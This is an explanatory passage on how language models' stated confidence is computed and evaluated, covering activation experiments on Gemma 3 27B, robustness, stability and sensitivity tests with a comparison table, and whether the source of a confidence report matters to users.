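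Experiments on activations give more direct evidence that a model's stated confidence has an internal source. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that Gemma 3 27B forms a confidence signal just after its answer, before it reaches the point where it must state a number. When the researchers replaced the activations just after the answer with those from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Comparing reports with outcomes could not have shown that this internal signal affects the stated number.

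### Rewording the prompt or the answer

A confidence report about an answer shouldn't change much when only the wording changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, proposed three tests of this kind:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't.
- Stability is the same calculation for different wordings of one answer.
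- Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

A simulation shows why calibration and ranking don't cover these properties. The simulated reporter based its confidence on the known difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero. Such a reporter is ideal if the target is the model's ability on the question, but it can't help a user choose between two different answers to the same question.

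The team then tested five sources of confidence on nine models and four sets of factual questions. These are the averages, with random numbers for comparison:

| Source of confidence | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
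| Probability of "True" | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Separate classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

The separate classifier, which reads the question and answer from outside the model, had the best Brier score but lower sensitivity than random numbers. Stated numbers were very stable when the answer's wording changed, but they also changed little when its meaning changed.

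Stated numbers were the least robust of the five real sources. The prompts varied the scale, the word for confidence, and whether the model gave a number or chose a phrase such as "highly likely". On one question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

These tests need no correctness labels, but they can't replace the other metrics. Always reporting 0.6 gives perfect robustness and stability scores. Sensitivity rises with any difference in confidence between answers, even if the worse answer gets the higher number. It also depends on scale. Rescaling token probabilities cut their sensitivity from 0.194 to 0.045.

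### Does the source matter to a user?

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer about a drug dose needs to know how often such answers are right. If answers reported at 0.9 are reliably right 90% of the time, that decision doesn't depend on whether the number came from the model's internal state, the topic or another program. When the model is certain of a wrong answer, a faithful report of 1 would do the user more harm than an unfaithful report of 0.2.

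Results from Xiao and colleagues support this view. When a user could tolerate errors in 5% of accepted answers, their outside predictor gave 30% more coverage (the share of answers accepted) than Llama3-70B's own token-based confidence. A developer who only wants to send doubtful answers to a person has little reason to prefer the model's self-assessment.

The source of a confidence report matters more when the questions change, because a record of past performance may not apply to a new subject. Xiao and colleagues' predictor transferred less well to new datasets than to new models. After rescaling with 5% of a new dataset, its calibration error matched that of a predictor trained on that dataset, but a user can't make this correction without graded answers from the new subject. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, output consistency was the signal that carried over to unfamiliar subjects,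 but it still gave high confidence to wrong answers that the model repeated consistently.
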